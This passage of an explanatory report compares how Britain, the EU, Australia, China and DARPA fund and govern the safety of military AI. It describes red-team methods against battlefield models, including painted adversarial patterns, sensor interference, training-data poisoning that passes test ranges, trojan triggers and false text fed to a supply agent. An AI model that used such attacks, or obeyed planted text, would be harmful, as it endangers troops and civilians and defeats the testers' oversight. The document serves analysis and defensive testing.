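|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything the software can accept | A holiday photograph of the right size |
| Operational | What the system should expect in use | Roads and vehicles seen from the air |
| Failure | Inputs that arrive when another part has broken | Pictures taken through a cracked lens |
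| Adversarial | Inputs that arrive during an attack | A tank painted to look like a bus |

Dstl counts the failure and adversarial domains as parts of the operational domain, so a team that follows the guide can't treat a painted tank as a case outside normal use.

The amount of evidence required should depend on the risk and on how widely the system will be used. Suppose that a drone fails dangerously once in 100,000 flying hours. If five drones each fly for 20 hours, the chance of such a failure is about 0.1 per cent. If 2,000 drones each fly for 500 hours, the army should expect ten. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that the rate is this low would take about 300,000 hours of trials without a failure, which might be reasonable for the large fleet but far too much for the small trial.

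Dstl doesn't say where to draw the line between them. It calls "how much is enough?" an unanswered question and advises teams to argue each case separately until the field agrees on good practice. If a team can't make a convincing case, it may have to control safety with conventional technology, as Collins Aerospace did with its taxiing monitor. Research managers did not have to follow this advice.

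### Joint Service Publication 936

The ministry made much of this compulsory in November 2024 through its rulebook *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. In the text, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

JSP 936 clearly covers research. All ministry staff must apply it in every phase of a system's life, and it lists first, among the people it particularly concerns, those who provide research "at all Technology Readiness Levels", a scale that runs from basic ideas to proven equipment. Its examples of systems in scope include software that recognises objects in surveillance images. The vehicle-spotting drone would therefore fall under the rules even if it had no weapon and its model was still working on stored photographs.

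| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| The board of each main organisation in the ministry | Send the second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence |
| The organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer | Make sure that every AI project has suitable assurance, and that any organisation taking over a project has set up clear accountability |
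| The senior owner of a medium- or high-risk project | Tell the responsible officer about it |
| The project team | Assess ethical risks at the start, analyse hazards and security threats, define the operating conditions, and demonstrate safe behaviour outside them |
| A team that buys AI | Require the supplier to show that it is competent, and document where the data came from |

The technical requirements resemble the clauses for the imaginary American drone programme. Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate. After retraining a model, they must test both its old and new behaviour. They must also look for ways someone could poison the data or mislead the model. If the ethical risks become unacceptable, they must halt development.

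JSP 936 sets no fixed thresholds for compliance. The Ministry of Defence declined to provide a scale of dependability and asks instead for confidence "commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". The ministry also tells teams to apply the rules in proportion to a project's maturity, so a basic-research team might reasonably comply with a few pages of notes. The people who decide whether those notes are enough will usually belong to the same organisation as the team. JSP 936 recommends independent ethics assurance but does not require it, even for large projects.

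The approval system also has a weakness. Teams rate the risk of each use of AI from minor to critical. Minor and moderate cases stay within the organisation, major ones go to a ministry-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under secretary or occasionally to ministers. The rating depends on the risk that would remain if the safeguards were "in place and working as intended". The drone team can therefore give its system a low rating by assuming that the operator will catch every bus labelled as a tank, before anyone has checked whether operators do. The ministry could fix this by letting teams count a safeguard only after testing it.

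The cover note describes the rules as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. It also raises a concern about handicapping research by accident. The detailed toolkit for rating ethical risks is in a second part of JSP 936. According to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of ethics discussion cards made with Dstl, the public can't see that toolkit, so outsiders can't judge how strict the ratings are.

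### From the British rules to British projects

*Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025, was the ministry's first public account of progress. It lists 17 organisations, including Dstl, that had appointed responsible officers, and describes the ministry's own work on responsible AI as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. All the officers reported that they needed more qualified people, which the ministry considers the most serious difficulty. Several organisations were also setting up groups to track risks as systems passed from researchers to operational units, a stage at which tools from American programmes have often been lost.

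The responsible officers oversee procedures but do not test or certify systems. The ministry's published summary of their statements doesn't include test results or the number of projects that a team changed or stopped because of JSP 936. The summary is decent evidence that the ministry is building an organisation to apply the rules, but it gives no indication of whether British military AI fails less often as a result.

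There is also a gap in contracts. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor a model's performance "at an appropriate rate" in service, since a model that tested well can get worse as conditions or enemy tactics change. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, finds that this duty has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. The responsible officers also asked for more consistent terms. Without them, the drone's supplier could deliver a model and be paid without any obligation to supply the data the ministry would need to check it a year later.

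Nobody seems to have published the cost of complying. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record that "Responsible AI is not free" and that the ministry had to budget for training, skills and technical assurance. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) show that the responsible officers were still considering how to find the resources to coordinate the work four months later. A team with money may still struggle to find independent help. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026), a guest article for a trade association, reports that supply of and demand for such services are both limited.

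The ministry has since begun to revise its policy with more emphasis on speed. At a meeting recorded in the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), outside advisers recommended considering the ethical risks of not using AI as well as the security risks of using it. They had last met ten months earlier, and asked to meet more often. In a June 2026 letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and other leaders told staff to adopt AI "faster than our adversaries". They promised work on a legal and ethical framework but didn't mention JSP 936.

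The letter includes a plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute, ways to quickly evaluate any model from any supplier. This could be very useful for general-purpose models that many units share. It would help the drone team less, because its testers would still need someone to fly out and photograph the right vehicles in the right weather.

### Conditions on European grants

The European Defence Fund pays companies and research bodies from different countries to develop defence technology together. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) established the fund and, as amended, provides €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research.

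Before signing a grant agreement, each group of applicants must assess the ethics of its own proposal. The European Commission, which runs the fund, screens the self-assessments with help from independent experts and orders a fuller review where it sees serious issues. It must reject proposals it considers ethically unacceptable, and it writes conditions for sensitive activities into the grant agreement. A condition for the drone might restrict how the team films people on public roads.

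Screening may work well for problems applicants recognise and describe. It is less likely to uncover a technical weakness they haven't noticed, and a model's poor performance in snow may not strike anyone as an ethical issue.

The fund also cannot support the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. In *The European Defence Fund*, the lawyer Anna Turek (2024) calls the regulation the first legally binding EU-level act to address autonomy in weapons explicitly.

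It is hard to say how much the limit excludes, because the regulation doesn't define meaningful human control and requires only that such control be possible. A company could argue that a drone that normally attacks on its own is eligible if it has a switch for the operator to take over. It could also argue that a drone that attacks only tanks does not strike humans, although tanks usually have people in them. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures can still receive money.

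The rules for selecting proposals give applicants little reason to emphasise safety. The six general criteria cover technical excellence, innovation, industrial competitiveness, independence from foreign suppliers, cross-border cooperation and the quality of the work plan. None mentions whether the product will be safe or hard to attack, though an evaluator could consider this under excellence.

The funding rates may do more, because before bonuses the fund pays at most 20 per cent of the cost of a prototype but up to 80 per cent of the cost of testing. If a company spends an extra €1 million on its drone, it may have to find €800,000 itself for a better prototype but only €200,000 for more tests. This gives the company an incentive to test, but it can use the money to test the drone's performance, such as its speed, rather than its safety.

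### What happens after a European award

Once work has started, the Commission must monitor the fund regularly and report on it every year. If the participating governments have appointed a project manager, the Commission consults the manager about progress before paying. Auditors check how recipients use the money. Recipients must also obtain any necessary approvals from national ethics committees and show them to the Commission on request. The regulation does not set up a separate technical inspection to test whether a drone can recognise objects correctly.

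Research teams must write a special report that includes the tests they performed. National authorities can read these reports under confidentiality rules, so a government considering buying the drone may learn a lot about its failures, but the public learns much less. The fund's official indicators count participants, projects, patents and jobs, so a project could do well on all of them even if its model fails in fog.

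The regulation required an interim evaluation to examine how the ethics procedures had worked up to July 2024. In *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*, ENAAT, a network that opposes the arms trade, asked the Commission for documents on the screening. The public page for the request doesn't show whether the network obtained them.

### The European Defence Agency on trustworthy AI

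The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, has dealt more directly with the engineering. Experts from ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus and Thales wrote its white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), as "food for thought" for governments and industry. The paper's recommendations are not binding.

One of them concerns models that change very quickly. The experts expect armed forces to update some models overnight, for instance to cope with a manoeuvre the enemy used that day. That leaves time for perhaps a few test flights. The white paper therefore recommends *incremental qualification*, in which teams test each update in controlled stages, assess its effects and use mission results to inform the next one. This is sensible, but teams would still have to show how much of the old evidence still applies after each retraining.

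The experts also want more of the burden to fall on run-time assurance. They list several problems for researchers:

- In a swarm, a manoeuvre that is safe for one drone may put it in the path of another, so the monitors have to coordinate.
- A system needs a reliable way to decide when a person should hand authority to it or take authority back.
- Monitors should detect attacks as they happen, including inputs designed to deceive a model.
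- A monitor must leave enough computing power, memory and energy for the system to do its job.

This research would be more useful for dangers that a monitor can measure, such as collisions, than for mistakes in recognising vehicles.

Other recommendations are easier to carry out. The experts propose a shared European database of AI risks and ways to reduce them, which could save each drone team from having to discover the same problems. They also want governments to measure how far military systems depend on particular AI software, such as the widely used frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch, and they call for impartial evaluations of AI products under realistic military conditions.

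### Australia's research centre

In 2017 the Australian government announced the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, with A$50 million in defence funding over seven years. The Queensland state government also contributed. The centre worked with companies and universities to build autonomous systems, and ran shared programmes on ethics and law and on assurance.

The centre's staff helped to write *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), with Kate Devitt as lead author, after a workshop of about 100 people from government, industry and universities. The method includes a checklist, a table for recording risks and a fuller plan for large programmes. The drone team could use it to assign someone to each risk before building anything, but it was not official policy, so the team could also ignore it. The centre also helped to produce a code of practice for autonomous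 vessels, which gave builders more specific guidance.

The centre was funded for a fixed term. In July 2023 the Australian government replaced the fund that supported it with the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, whose main purpose is to get new technology into service quickly. The centre's guides can remain useful without it if someone keeps them up to date.

Australian teams also have to work with allies whose policies differ. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording of three policies. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A system that all three would accept in principle might still need separate evidence for each.

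### What outsiders can see of China

China publishes a yearly total for defence spending but nothing like the American justification books. Its 2019 defence white paper divided spending into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment, which took 41 per cent in 2017, included research and testing as well as purchases and repairs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much goes to research, let alone how much of that goes to safety.

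Procurement notices give some idea of what the Chinese military buys. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown's CSET, examined 343 AI-related contracts from Chinese military records published in 2020. Such records leave out the most secret work. They are also a poor guide to safety research, because a buyer can advertise for a drone without describing how it will be tested. American budget entries have the same problem, but an American reader can at least look up the program element and the solicitation.

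Chinese military writers are more open about the difficulties. Sam Bresnick, also of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The Chinese experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing, vulnerability to attack and whether commanders could trust AI. The Defense Science Board had raised much the same concerns about American systems.

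The articles are good evidence that Chinese specialists know about these problems, but weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories do, since an author who wants money for testing has a reason to stress how bad the testing is. China may also be spending money on safety even though no budget for it is visible.

### What the comparison can show

| | Main form of provision | Known cost | What is public about results |
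|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Ministry-wide rules and named officers | No total found | Progress on staff, training and procedures |
| European Union | Conditions on grants | No separate sum found | Counts of projects, participants, patents and jobs |
| Australia | A research centre, now past its original term | A$50 million of defence money for the whole centre | Methods and guides |
| China | Not visible | Not visible | Experts' concerns, but no test results |

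Britain has the strongest written provision for early research, because its rules cover every project and name the people responsible. The European Commission can enforce the EU's conditions by refusing to sign a grant agreement, but those conditions mostly concern ethics and law. Australia's centre could study assurance in depth, but like the specialised American programmes, it needed other teams to adopt its results.

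None of the four seems to have published evidence that its provisions make military AI safer. American research programmes have done better at this. In HACMS, for example, a red team ran attacks before and after the engineers rebuilt the software.

Britain could attempt a similar comparison by measuring what share of projects reach late testing with a serious fault, among those that began before JSP 936 and those that began after it. If the rules cut that share from a half to a quarter, the ministry would need about 55 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to test both groups equally thoroughly, because better testing after 2024 would uncover more faults and could make the rules look harmful.

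## Since 2024: attacking whole systems and seeking mathematical guarantees

The HACMS red team attacked whole vehicles that ran ordinary software, while GARD and TrojAI tested machine-learned models, mostly outside vehicles. DARPA has since combined the two approaches in SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), whose red team attacks the AI in working ground vehicles and drones. Other DARPA programmes seek mathematical ways to predict when a model will perform, or pair models with rules that people can check.

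### One red team, many tool builders

The security risks of battlefield AI in operation "remain largely unknown", according to *SABER*, the web page for the DARPA programme of the same name. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate a model by altering its input, but they have mostly shown this in laboratories, where they control the image and can often read the model. In the programme's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats those results as an upper limit on what a real attacker could achieve. A real attacker has to obtain the model or work without it, and then get a deceptive pattern in front of a moving camera in whatever light there is.

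Several companies build tools for particular kinds of attack, and another combines them into a single kit. A government team, which may come from national laboratories and research centres, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The companies and the government team form one red team. The vehicles come from "blue teams" that have already developed them with government money.

The tools fall into four groups: physical changes to the surroundings, deceptive inputs calculated from a model, computer intrusion, and electronic warfare, such as interference with a sensor. The red team can combine them, but the attack has to work through the AI. For example, the team may break into a vehicle's computer to corrupt its model's input, but not to turn the wheels directly.

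Each exercise includes a working system for retraining the vehicle's model, and the red team may also try to corrupt the data that goes into it. DARPA gives the example of a model that gets worse in one kind of environment but still does well on test ranges, and so would pass the trials that officials rely on. When a prospective bidder asked whether the blue team would be required to train on the corrupted data, DARPA offered "no guarantees". The attack may therefore fail because the blue team never uses the data, as might happen in a war.

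DARPA also plans to vary how much the attackers know, from full white-box access to the model to no access at all, where they can't even submit a picture to it. This comparison could be one of the most useful results, because it would show how much the army can protect its drones by guarding the model file. Guarding the file would help a lot against attacks that need full access, but wouldn't help against attacks that work without any.

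### The two exercises

The targets differ enough that a technique that works on both may well work on other vehicles.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across rough terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser scanner, radar | Cameras and probably thermal imaging |
| Movement | Mostly along predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
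| What the attackers try to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned location | West Coast | East Coast |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. The programme takes 24 months, including four months of preparation before the exercises and two months at the end for writing up.

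DARPA said it was worried about systems in the field, but the exercises target prototypes that the military could deploy within one to three years, so they don't establish how vulnerable units' existing equipment is. DARPA also told bidders to assume that the vehicles would operate alone, so the exercises may reveal little about swarms. One bidder thought the ground vehicle came from RACER, a DARPA programme on fast off-road driving that has since held its final experiment, and DARPA's answer didn't correct this.

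The contracts have been fairly small. BAE Systems received $3.9 million on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same day, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

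No results from the exercises appear to be public. DARPA had planned to start the programme in November 2025. If it instead began with the February awards, the baseline experiment was due in June 2026 and the last ground experiment in February 2027. Outsiders may learn little even then, because everyone at the exercises needs a secret clearance or higher and researchers need DARPA's approval before they publish.

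### How DARPA scores the attackers

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as

*R* = 1 / (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to one, and DARPA can change them to suit each exercise. The red team is supposed to raise *R* above its baseline by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

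Suppose a ground vehicle averages 10 m/s normally and 8 m/s under the first attacks, so *P* is 0.8. Let *T* be 0.6 and *C* 0.4, with a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.25 on each of the others. The weighted sum is 0.65 and *R* is 1.54. To reach the final target, the red team must reduce the sum to 0.46. It can do this by slowing the vehicle to 4.3 m/s, or by leaving it at 8 m/s and cutting the combined time and cost by about three-quarters.

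Both results would worry an army, since an enemy can keep repeating an attack that needs few resources. But they call for different responses, so anyone using the results will need *P*, *T* and *C* separately. Because *R* measures the attackers, a 40 per cent rise would mean that the testers had improved, not that the vehicle had become safer or more dangerous.

DARPA excluded defensive work from SABER. The red team will share its findings with the blue teams, but making the vehicles harder to attack is "not in scope", so the programme could end without anyone having fixed a serious weakness that the red team found in a drone. In HACMS, by contrast, each new attack also tested the engineers' repairs.

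### What a field exercise adds, and what it loses

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data and the links between them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a similar criticism of generative AI testing, finding that red teams mostly look for faults in individual models and neglect how models, users and surroundings interact.

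The difference can be large. Suppose that a painted pattern fools the drone's camera model 90 per cent of the time on a computer. In the field, the drone might see the pattern from a suitable angle on half its passes, and the light might be good enough on 60 per cent of those. The thermal sensor might then go along with the camera's mistake 40 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds in

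0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 11 per cent

of passes. If the enemy can also disturb the thermal sensor, so that it goes along with the mistake 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 24 per cent. A test of the camera model alone would give 90 per cent in both cases. It would exaggerate the danger, and it would miss how much the enemy gains by combining two attacks.

DARPA also plans to account for how an attack affects the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle. A supervisor may notice that the drone is behaving strangely and call it back, or may trust a mistaken display, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

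Tests this realistic allow only a small number of trials. If a drone flies ten missions a day for seven days, half of them under attack, there are 35 missions of each kind. Suppose 90 per cent succeed normally and 60 per cent succeed under attack. The measured drop is 30 percentage points, but the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49. If the attackers spread their 35 missions over four levels of inside knowledge, each level gets about nine. Six successful missions out of nine are compatible with a true success rate from 30 to 93 per cent, so the exercise could easily fail to show whether inside knowledge mattered.

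It is also hard to hold conditions steady. With a February start, the ground vehicle's baseline test would take place in early summer and its final test in winter, when the light and vegetation are different. A rise in *R* could then be partly due to seasonal conditions such as mud. The second exercise changes the vehicle, the place and perhaps the weights, so its scores could hardly be compared with those of the first.

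A laboratory can repeat the same attack on the same 10,000 pictures as often as needed, so it makes sense to use field exercises to discover which attacks matter and the laboratory to measure them. DARPA seems to plan something like this, since the tool builders return to their own facilities between experiments. The agency says in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that it wants the exercises to be more than one-off checks.

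Someone will have to run the red team after the 24 months. Bastian told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that, as of March 2025, the military had no testing ground for such a team and no guidelines for certifying one. DARPA's intended partners include the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, US Cyber Command and an Army office that runs simulation and training. Naming them at the start gives SABER a better chance than GARD had, though it doesn't commit them to funding the work.

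### Mathematics for when a model will perform

A red team finds only the weaknesses it looks for. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, which opened to bidders in 2024, tries to predict from a limited set of tests how a generative model will perform on untested problems. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, people now evaluate models with quizzes like those given to people, and there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answers when the questions are simply reworded.

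In the solicitation, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the agency set out three levels of difficulty.

| Level | What researchers should predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on problems close to the tested ones | Whether a model still answers a question about fuel stocks after an officer rewords it |
| Classes of problem | Results on a whole kind of task, or a combination of skills | Whether it can summarise a report and then put the events in order |
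| Natural classes | Which kinds of problem suit a model's design | Whether the model Llama or the model Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning |

One of the tools DARPA suggested is *Lipschitz continuity*, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let *f*(*x*) be the score a model gives to the right answer for an input *x*. If the score never changes by more than *L* for each unit of change in the input, then for any two inputs

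|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *d* is the distance between them. Suppose that the model gives the right answer a score of 0.9 and will choose it as long as the score stays above 0.5. If *L* is 2, the model gets every input within a distance of 0.2 right, including all those that nobody has tried.

But *L* can be enormous. The simplest way to calculate an upper limit on *L* for a network is to multiply the limits for its layers. If each of 100 layers can enlarge a change by 10 per cent, *L* could be as high as 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and the guaranteed distance shrinks to 0.00003. Real networks probably enlarge changes much less than that, but proving it requires better mathematics. Researchers also need a measure of distance that reflects meaning in language, since adding the single word "not" to an order reverses its meaning and a complete rewording can leave it unchanged.

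Theory can also help testers choose what to measure. DARPA cites research on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger, which found that the scoring method had produced the jump. Suppose that an answer has ten words and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, a model that gets 80 per cent of words right will get 11 per cent of answers right. That rises to 35 per cent of answers when 90 per cent of words are right, and to 90 per cent of answers when 99 per cent of words are right. Testers who score individual words can therefore see the ability developing before the score for whole answers rises sharply.

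As in GARD, no organisation can both develop a theory and judge it. Kitware has $3.7 million to build the test software, MAGNET, described in its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The theorists predict how a model will behave, and MAGNET checks the predictions on large datasets and full-scale models. It also generates difficult problems outside the usual subjects. Kitware proposes "evaluation cards" that record in advance what a developer claims and under which conditions. This would make it harder to reinterpret a claim once the results are in. The research institute SRI International won another AIQ contract in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025).

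For specific problems, a prediction must be within 5 per cent of the measured value. If a model scores 80 per cent, the prediction must be between 76 and 84 per cent. Measuring the score that precisely takes about 380 questions on its own, so the target is demanding but testable.

Even a commander who knew in advance that a model would score exactly 80 per cent would not know which fifth of its answers would be wrong. *PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for predicting language models' errors question by question. An average score may be enough to choose between two models for sorting maintenance reports, but not to act on a single answer about where friendly troops are.

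DARPA budgeted for the programme to start in January 2025 and run in two 18-month phases, the first on specific problems and classes, the second on combinations of classes and on model designs. After a year, the programme's manager, Shafto, still said in a conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, that the field had "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Shafto promises an account of progress in the published abstract but gives no figures, so people outside the programme cannot yet tell how close the theorists are to the 5 per cent target.

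### A guarantee with a condition attached

Related research outside the programme shows what a guarantee might look like and where it could fail. Some conventional algorithms can use a model's predictions without depending on them. Suppose a program must find one record in a sorted list of a million. Ordinary search, which halves the list each time, takes about 20 steps. If a model predicts the record's position, the program can start there and search outwards in growing jumps. This takes about 8 steps if the prediction is 16 places off and about 40 if it is useless.

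The program's proved worst case holds however bad the model is, but the saving depends on the model's guesses being close. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of such methods, found no work that proves the required accuracy for any particular language model over all the inputs a theorem covers. Stated confidence that is right on average isn't enough, because the theorem may require every guess to be within a certain error.

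The Stanford group had the same difficulty with taxiing aircraft, where its proof held only for images that a second network could generate. For military use, the unconditional part of the guarantee is the valuable one, because an engineer who knows that the worst case is 40 steps can plan for it and treat the model's help as a bonus.

### Combining learning with rules

DARPA's Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR), which began in 2022, tries to make more of a system's behaviour provable by building explicit rules into it. The programme's first manager was Sandeep Neema, who had run Assured Autonomy. The learned part of the system processes messy data such as camera images, and the symbolic part reasons with statements people can read.

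The vehicle-spotting drone could use one network to detect turrets and another to detect tracks, with a written rule that a tank must have both. Engineers can then prove that the drone will never report a tank unless the networks have detected both a turret and tracks. If the turret network is wrong on 2 per cent of buses and the track network on 3 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.06 per cent. This is a large improvement on a single network whose classifications nobody can explain. It also partly answers Cofer's question about what could monitor a recognition model.

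However, the same shadow might confuse both networks, in which case the joint error could be as high as 2 per cent. The rule can also be wrong. If a camouflage net hid the tracks of a real tank, the drone would miss it every time. The proof also doesn't cover the networks, so an enemy who can fool both of them can make the system reach a false conclusion even though its reasoning is valid.

DARPA chose a test task in which rules are useful. An autonomous system must work out who in a crowded, changing city is friendly, hostile or neutral, and which routes are safe. Much of this can't be determined from a single image. A vehicle that looks harmless may be part of a convoy, for example, and people can write down what they know about convoys as rules. The task also tests the method's weakness, because cities contain many exceptions to any rule.

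### Measuring ethical difficulty

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a DARPA programme from 2024, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA told its teams to use the Defense Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI as a guide, so ASIMOV is partly an attempt to quantify existing principles for the first time.

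Testers generate many versions of a scenario and make them gradually harder. An armed version of the drone might first find a tank alone in a field. In later versions the tank stands 500 m from a school, then 50 m. Next, the camera loses sight of the school playground, and then the operator's radio cuts out. Testers can see at what point the drone stops acting as its commander intended, and whether it asks for help before then. The results are more informative than a single pass-or-fail result because they show a commander which situations to keep the drone out of.

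The hard part is deciding what counts as the right answer. If six officers out of ten would hold fire in some situation and four would not, a drone that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen officer 60 per cent of the time, and no drone could do better. A score of 60 would be perfect in that scenario but poor in an easy one. The measure of difficulty is supposed to allow for this, but it makes the result depend on which officers the researchers ask. Some people would also object that an ethics score gives false comfort, since a machine can match people's choices in a simulation without understanding why they made them. That is a good reason not to treat the score as permission to attack, but a less convincing reason not to run the test, because a system that makes bad choices in simulation is worth catching early.

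### Language models and agents

None of these programmes was designed mainly for the commercial language models that the Pentagon now buys. DARPA restricted SABER to *discriminative* AI, meaning models that interpret data rather than generate text or images, because it expected the military to use those widely in the near term. Bastian also told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing generative models and had paid less attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield.

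That division of labour is reasonable for testing models, but not for testing systems. An *agent*, a language model that can use other software, might handle a brigade's supplies by reading messages, looking up stocks and placing orders. An enemy could try to insert false text into any of the agent's sources, and a test that only puts questions to the model would miss this. Several of SABER's ideas would carry over well to testing agents, including attacking through any route, varying the attackers' inside knowledge and scoring the damage to the mission, but the printed patterns and sensor interference would not. Majumdar and colleagues propose this wider kind of red-teaming for generative AI, covering a system's whole development as well as the model.

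AIQ studies language models. DARPA required tests on Llama and at least one other open model, from a list that included Phi-2, which was small even in 2024. It planned to "close" these models by training them further, presumably so that the theorists would work on models they could not look up. Kitware now describes testing current, full-scale models. But in its first phase AIQ predicts answers to problems, while an agent takes a long series of actions. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, it will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its errors would do better, and one that builds on them could do much more damage than this figure suggests. The second phase, on combinations of skills, is closer to this problem.

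Explicit rules may be useful sooner. If a language model is used to order fuel, a short program can block any order for more than a week's supply, and engineers can prove that it always will. This is another use of run-time assurance, and it would not catch a plausible order sent to the wrong unit.

Commercial models raise further difficulties. The supplier may replace a model within months, and evaluators would need the supplier's cooperation to apply a theory that requires the model's parameters.

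## 2025 and 2026: faster fielding and a smaller testing office in the United States

AI companies release new models every few months, and in January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its forces should have the latest ones within 30 days of release. That spring it requested its largest-ever budget for drones. It had already cut the civilian posts in its independent testing office by about three-quarters. Most of the written rules on AI safety stayed in place, but there were fewer people to apply them.

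### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026) issued its new AI strategy, a six-page memorandum, on 9 January. In it, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wants units to get new software early, report back within days, and receive updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He accepts that some of this software will be flawed because, he writes, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth doesn't define alignment, but the term usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intended.

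Seven projects are to set the pace. One, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Each product's intended users were to demonstrate it for the first time within six months.

Hegseth also tells officials to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing and certification alongside contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing itself is a blocker, though the wording could also mean that testers face blockers. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. On its face, that power covers the department's own AI guidance but not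 tests that the law requires.

Funding is supposed to depend on results, which Hegseth wants measured by how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. None of these measures directly counts errors or successful attacks, although a bad enough failure would presumably show up in the effect on missions. Research managers already had more to gain from handing over a prototype than from finding its faults, and these measures strengthen that incentive.

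The argument for speed is strongest when soldiers are dying for lack of the equipment. Imagine a drone that would save four soldiers a month, and three months of tests with a 15 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 20 people. Waiting for the tests costs 12 lives and saves three on average, so the army should send the drone. In peacetime the same three months cost no lives and still save three. Hegseth tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", which assumes the answer to the most important question in the calculation. (American forces did carry out operations in 2026, so the assumption was not far-fetched.)

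If every drone runs the same model, an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one can fool them all, and the army could lose the use of the whole fleet in a day.

Early use does reveal common faults, but it is a poor way to find deliberate ones. A unit whose 20 drones each fly ten times a week makes 200 flights a week, so a fault that appears once in 50 flights will probably turn up several times in the first week. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights will take about five weeks to appear, on average. But a trojan that responds to a yellow square will stay hidden until an enemy paints one, however quickly the unit reports its problems.

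### The Autonomous Warfare Group's budget

The largest effort to speed up fielding is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over from Replicator, an initiative begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones. According to the Defense One commentary *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, Replicator's drones had persistent technical faults, and many of the systems on offer were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Replicator also failed to obtain software that could command large, mixed swarms. Slow procurement and the difficulty of finding products that worked both contributed to its problems.

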